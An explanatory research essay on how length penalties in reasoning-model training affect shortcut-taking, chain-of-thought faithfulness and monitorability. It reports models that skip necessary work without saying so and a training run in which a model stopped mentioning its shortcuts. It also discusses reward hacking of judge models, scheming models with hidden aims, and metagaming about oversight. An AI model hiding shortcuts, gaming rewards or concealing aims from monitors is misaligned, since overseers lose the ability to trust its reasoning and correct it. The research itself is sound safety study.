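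Developers can also let users decide how long a model reasons. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the South Korean company Naver trained its model with L1's rewards. Naver added the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens" to the prompts, with N set to 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384. It first trained the model for about 300 steps to match an exact length, so that the model would learn to control its length, and then for about 100 steps to stay within a maximum length, so that it would use fewer tokens where possible.

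In Aggarwal and Welleck's experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model missed the requested length by about 3% on average on mathematics problems, and by 20% to 40% on other subjects. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length, so each doubling of the length brought a similar gain.

With exact targets, L1 was about one percentage point less accurate than a comparison model trained without targets, mostly because of the AIME problems. The version with maximum lengths matched the comparison model's accuracy and sometimes used half as many tokens as the exact version. Both L1 and the comparison model were trained with a 4,000-token limit, so the result does not show that a model with a token budget can be as accurate as one that reasons for much longer.

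A token budget in the prompt lets one model serve users who value accuracy and speed differently. But users often do not know how hard a problem is before the model attempts it. An exact target gives an easy problem as many tokens as a hard one, while a maximum leaves the model to determine when it can stop early.

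## What a price on length leaves undecided

Discounts, penalties and budgets all make a reward depend on length, but the reward still uses only whether the answer is right and how many tokens the trajectory took. Methods that match on both get the same score, and a method that skips necessary work can score higher than one that does it.

### Two methods with the same length

Here are two ways to multiply 17 by 6:

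- 10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = 42. 60 + 42 = 102.
- 20 × 6 = 120. 3 × 6 = 18. 120 − 18 = 102.

If each number is one token, the two solutions have the same length. Every discount, penalty and budget then gives them the same reward. Williams's two-option learner would drift towards one or the other by chance, as it did when the reward ignored length.

Two methods can also have the same average length. Suppose one always takes 300 tokens, the other takes 100 or 500 with equal probability, and both are always right. A fixed penalty per token gives them the same average reward. A discount factor of 0.999 gives the steady method 0.741 and the variable one 0.756 on average, while a cap of 400 tokens gives them 1 and 0.5. Which method scores higher depends on the form of the penalty, although the soundness of the reasoning is the same in every case. Penalizing something else as well, such as backtracking,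 would separate some of these methods and leave others tied, as with the sorting algorithms.

### Shortcuts that are shorter and usually right

A length penalty can also favor the wrong method. Suppose a model has to count the spelling mistakes in a text, and in every training text the mistakes are all in the first half. Reading only the first half always gives the right count in training and takes about half the tokens. An outcome-only reward scores this shortcut and a full reading equally, but adding any length penalty makes the shortcut score higher.

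Moving the discount factor closer to 1 does not help here. Under Blackwell optimality, a longer method is better than a shorter one only if the shorter one fails more often on the training problems, and this shortcut never fails on them. Engineers would have to change the problems so that the shortcut sometimes fails, as with the coin in CoinRun.

Luc Feron and a co-author tested for shortcuts of this kind in *Side effects of length penalty in RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's reward, which penalizes length only in correct answers, and then gave it a text of 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word. Before training, the model recited the text word by word and counted the misspellings correctly in 94% of attempts. After training with a penalty coefficient of 0.4, its count was correct in 84%. In half of the wrong attempts, the model went through the text paragraph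 by paragraph and found no mistakes.

With about 100 attempts per model, the drop is a little over two standard errors, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The change of method is more informative than the drop. The model chose the coarser check at the start of its reasoning, before it had generated many tokens, and an instruction to think step by step brought the careful method back. The penalty had applied only to mathematics problems, so the habit carried over to a different kind of task.

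The same study found a milder shortcut in programming. The researchers asked a more heavily penalized model to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. On two tasks, it often stopped copying at the place where the function had been, after which nothing needed editing. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part needed an edit, performance recovered fully. A second language model that read the reasoning could not detect the omission, because the reasoning did not mention it.

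### Steps that move out of the text

A penalty on tokens applies only to the computation that a model writes out. A standard transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whatever the problem, so an extra step inside the network doesn't make the output longer.

In the two-chain task, a deep enough network could look two edges ahead and write only every second vertex. It would finish in about half as many steps as direct traversal, so a length penalty would favor it. Ran-Milo and colleagues' result on network depth limits this compression, since long enough chains still need more written steps.

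*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) introduced a training method that moves written reasoning steps into a model's hidden states in stages. Even when a model could not move all the steps there, the method shortened the text and kept accuracy. A drop in token count could therefore mean that the model is doing less work or that it is doing the same work in its hidden states.

A short trajectory can also come from guessing. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that predicts users' search queries, points out that a trajectory may be short because the user's intent was obvious or because the model named a popular query without using the input. With a fixed length penalty, the model went through a stage of predicting queries directly, with little visible reasoning, but it did not last. Under continued pressure from the penalty, the reasoning disappeared faster than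 the model could learn to keep basing its queries on the input.

Written steps can lose their connection to the answer even without a length penalty. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on synthetic problems with a prompt, an intermediate step and an answer, and added errors to the data. The models used the written step when errors were few, but switched abruptly to computing the answer without it once the error rate passed a threshold. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) found correct answers next to contradictory steps in sorting and comparison tasks, but only midway through training. By the end, steps and answers agreed again.

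A model can also save tokens by writing in a shorthand that people cannot follow. Dropping filler words is a mild example. But there is little evidence that length penalties lead to unreadable text. The best-known unreadable reasoning comes from OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A contributor to *The unintelligibility is ours*, a forum discussion, doubts that o3 learned this style to save tokens, since repeating a word saves none. The contributor suggests that the style drifted because nothing in training rewarded o3 for writing like a person.

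### Faithfulness and monitoring after length training

Readable reasoning matters because people use it for oversight. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its answers, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect a property of the model's behavior, such as the influence of a misleading hint.

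Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of length training in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three models of four to eight billion parameters on 2,223 competition problems, using each of ThinkPrune's token cap, L1's target lengths and Kimi k1.5's group-relative penalty. They tested L1 at three budgets, which made 15 settings.

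To measure faithfulness, they had other language models predict how the trained model would answer a related question, with and without its reasoning on the original one. The score is

(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 72% with it, the score is 0.12/0.40, or 30%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings.

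| Model and training | Change in reasoning length | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about −70% | 38.4% → about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, group penalty | −75% | 32.7% → 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, group penalty | −65% | 29.8% → 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, token cap | −42% | no reduction |
| Olmo3-7B, token cap | −29% | no reduction |

The losses came from the models becoming less consistent more than from missing text. The models gave different answers when asked the same question again, and no explanation can make such answers predictable. Changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) but only weakly with changes in length (0.46).

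One of the tasks was to predict diabetes from patient records. The original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After training with L1, it answered yes in 91% of samples when glucose was in the diabetic range, about half when it was prediabetic and a quarter when it was normal. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor. The faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

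Monitoring held up better. In one test, the prompt revealed the user's views, and a monitor had to tell from the reasoning whether those views had swayed the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues scored the monitor from 0 to 1, based on how well it caught real influences and avoided false alarms. Training lowered the monitor's score by at most 0.08 for any model, even when it shortened the reasoning by up to 70%.

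In another test, medical questions came with a misleading cue, such as a remark that most colleagues favor a particular wrong answer. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But at L1's smallest budget of 512 tokens, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B dropping from 0.87 to 0.62. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. The monitor classified 40% of its responses that followed the cue as having ignored it, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue as support for a conclusion it seemed to have reached on medical grounds.

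Feron and a co-author got a more favorable result from a similar test. They added hints to 5,000 multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. In three models, the more the length penalty had shortened the reasoning, the more often the model gave the hint as a reason for its choice. In the most heavily penalized version of Qwen3-4B, about 59% of the increase in mentions of the hint remained after they accounted for the shorter responses, and they could not explain the remainder.

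Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, that their penalty reduced faithfulness. They searched the reasoning for words such as "professor", a method that also counts responses that mention the hint and then set it aside. When Feron and the co-author counted mentions the same way, they largely reproduced the earlier figures. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the definition of faithfulness.

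Other results are mixed too. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, although their models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would make monitoring harder and confirmed this on toy tasks. Long reasoning does not guarantee easy monitoring either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training with a longer context may reduce gains in monitorability even when it improves performance.

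Moderate length pressure has not so far made monitoring much harder, and the clearest losses came with severe compression. Lewis-Lim and Feron tested only small models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared their models with the starting versions, so some of the lost consistency may come from the additional training rather than the length pressure.

### Direct pressure on written reasoning

Training that acts directly on the content of reasoning can do more damage. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run of this kind, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning rather than on its length.

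During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, though it comes from one small run that was not used to produce any released model.

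A length penalty does not specifically discourage a model from admitting that it used a shortcut, because it penalizes all sentences of the same length equally. It may still remove the admission along with other text that does not help reach the answer, as happened with the medical cues at the smallest budget.

### Rewarding the steps themselves

If engineers want a particular method, they can reward its steps. A process reward can distinguish the two solutions to 17 × 6, for example by accepting only the one that splits 17 into 10 and 7.

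A process reward can also make a method much easier to learn. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu et al., 2026) analyzes a one-layer transformer that learns functions such as parity through intermediate steps. To find the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, the model can write the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1. The process reward checks each step against what the model wrote before, so if the model wrongly writes 0 as its second parity, it can still earn the reward for the third step by writing 1. Every step therefore gets a valid signal from the start of training, and the model can learn all the steps at once.

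Rewarding only the final answer can make a task hard to learn, much as the model learned almost nothing from distant starting points on the two-chain task. Suppose each step follows correctly from the one before it 60% of the time, and each error flips the final parity. With ten steps, a small improvement in one step's accuracy raises the chance of a correct final answer by only about 0.0000005 times that improvement. Under a process reward, the same improvement raises that step's expected reward by the full amount.

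Lyu and colleagues also show that supervised training on worked solutions can have the same advantage. The model can also learn all the steps at once this way if it sees the correct earlier steps while it learns each later one. If it has to continue from its own earlier steps instead, it learns the steps one after another.

A process reward needs careful design to make reasoning efficient. On the two-chain task, a checker that approves every move along an edge also approves backward moves. Suppose instead that each forward step earns 1 and each backward step loses 1. A walker that starts d steps from the end then earns d whatever route it takes there, because every backward step needs an extra forward step to offset it. Direct traversal and the random walk therefore earn the same total again. If backward steps carry no penalty, wandering earns more. The total reward favors the direct route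 only if a backward step loses more than a forward step earns.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *REChart*, reward reasoning for what it adds to the answer. Their model edits charts by writing code. During training, they stop its reasoning at a random budget and generate one answer with the last segment of reasoning and one without it. The efficiency reward is

max(quality with the segment − quality without it, 0)

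A final segment that only repeats earlier checks receives no reward from this term. The total reward weights this term and the quality of the finished chart equally.

Most of the reduction in reasoning length came from training on worked examples, which cut the model's average from 8,329 tokens to 2,436 because the researchers had pruned unproductive stretches from the examples. Reinforcement learning with random budgets then brought the average to about 2,344. With an efficiency reward added, the same training brought it to 1,749, about a quarter lower than without the reward. Quality was slightly higher on one of three tests and slightly lower on the other two.

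A model could exploit this reward by saving its useful work for the end. If the final chart has a quality of 0.8 but the last segment did not improve it, the total reward is 0.4. If the final chart has a quality of 0.6 but was at 0.1 before the last segment, the total is 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. The random budgets discourage this, because a model that puts off the useful work may be cut off before doing it.

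Process rewards, which score each step, also typically require costly human supervision, and Chitra (2025), in *Reasoning without Regret*, proposes deriving them from outcomes instead. Many systems use a second model as the judge, but the policy can learn to exploit it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a strong length bias in such judges. It also describes models that produce repetitive thoughts or useless rounds of self-correction when the judge favors dense logical steps.

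Averaging the step scores does not solve this. If a solution has four easy steps that score 1 and a doubtful one that scores 0.4, its average is 0.88. Adding ten correct restatements that each score 1 raises the average to 0.96 without improving the doubtful step. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried rewards for longer responses and for more complex reasoning actions, and observed that models exploit rewards biased towards length.

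A process reward can determine the reasoning algorithm a model writes out without determining the one it uses internally, because even a perfect judge scores only the text. The reward can train a model to write the correct running parities, but the network could compute each one in several ways, or compute the final answer directly from the prompt.

### Would a charge for length discourage hidden aims?

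Alignment researchers worry that a model could behave well in training only because it has worked out that good behavior protects some hidden aim. A reward for answers could not separate this model from one that simply tries to do the task, because both would give the same answers. Researchers have considered this as a case in which a penalty on reasoning might favor the second, better model.

Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith, whose 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines models with hidden aims, both discuss an argument from speed. Besides solving the problem, a model with a hidden aim has to work out that cooperating now serves its aim later. This reasoning takes extra computation, so if training favors less computation, it should favor a model without a hidden aim.

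The extra reasoning may be very short, though. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, 20 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.002, which a gain of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy would offset. A small but consistent disadvantage could still add up over many updates. But a model might not need to deliberate every time. Once it has settled on cooperating during training, it could do so by habit, without the extra tokens.

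The deliberation may also never appear in tokens. A length penalty would then not penalize it, although the deliberation might compete with other computation for the network's limited capacity. OpenAI researchers study a related behavior they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people might be grading or overseeing it. They report that such reasoning increased across several kinds of tests and caution that it may not stay legible in the chain of thought. If a length penalty removed only the written part, monitors would lose evidence of the model's aim, but the aim would remain. They would then need access to the network's internal activity. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) considers this kind of monitoring for models that reason without readable text.

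A length penalty also penalizes reasoning that people want, such as thinking about whether a request is harmful. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, Feron and a co-author found that penalized models refused tersely more often and explained their refusals less often, while the overall refusal rate changed only slightly.

None of these length-training experiments tested for hidden aims, so the speed argument still rests on reasoning about how much extra thinking such aims require. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Applied to models trained with and without a length penalty, it might show whether the penalty reduces deliberation about hidden aims or only how much of it the model writes down.
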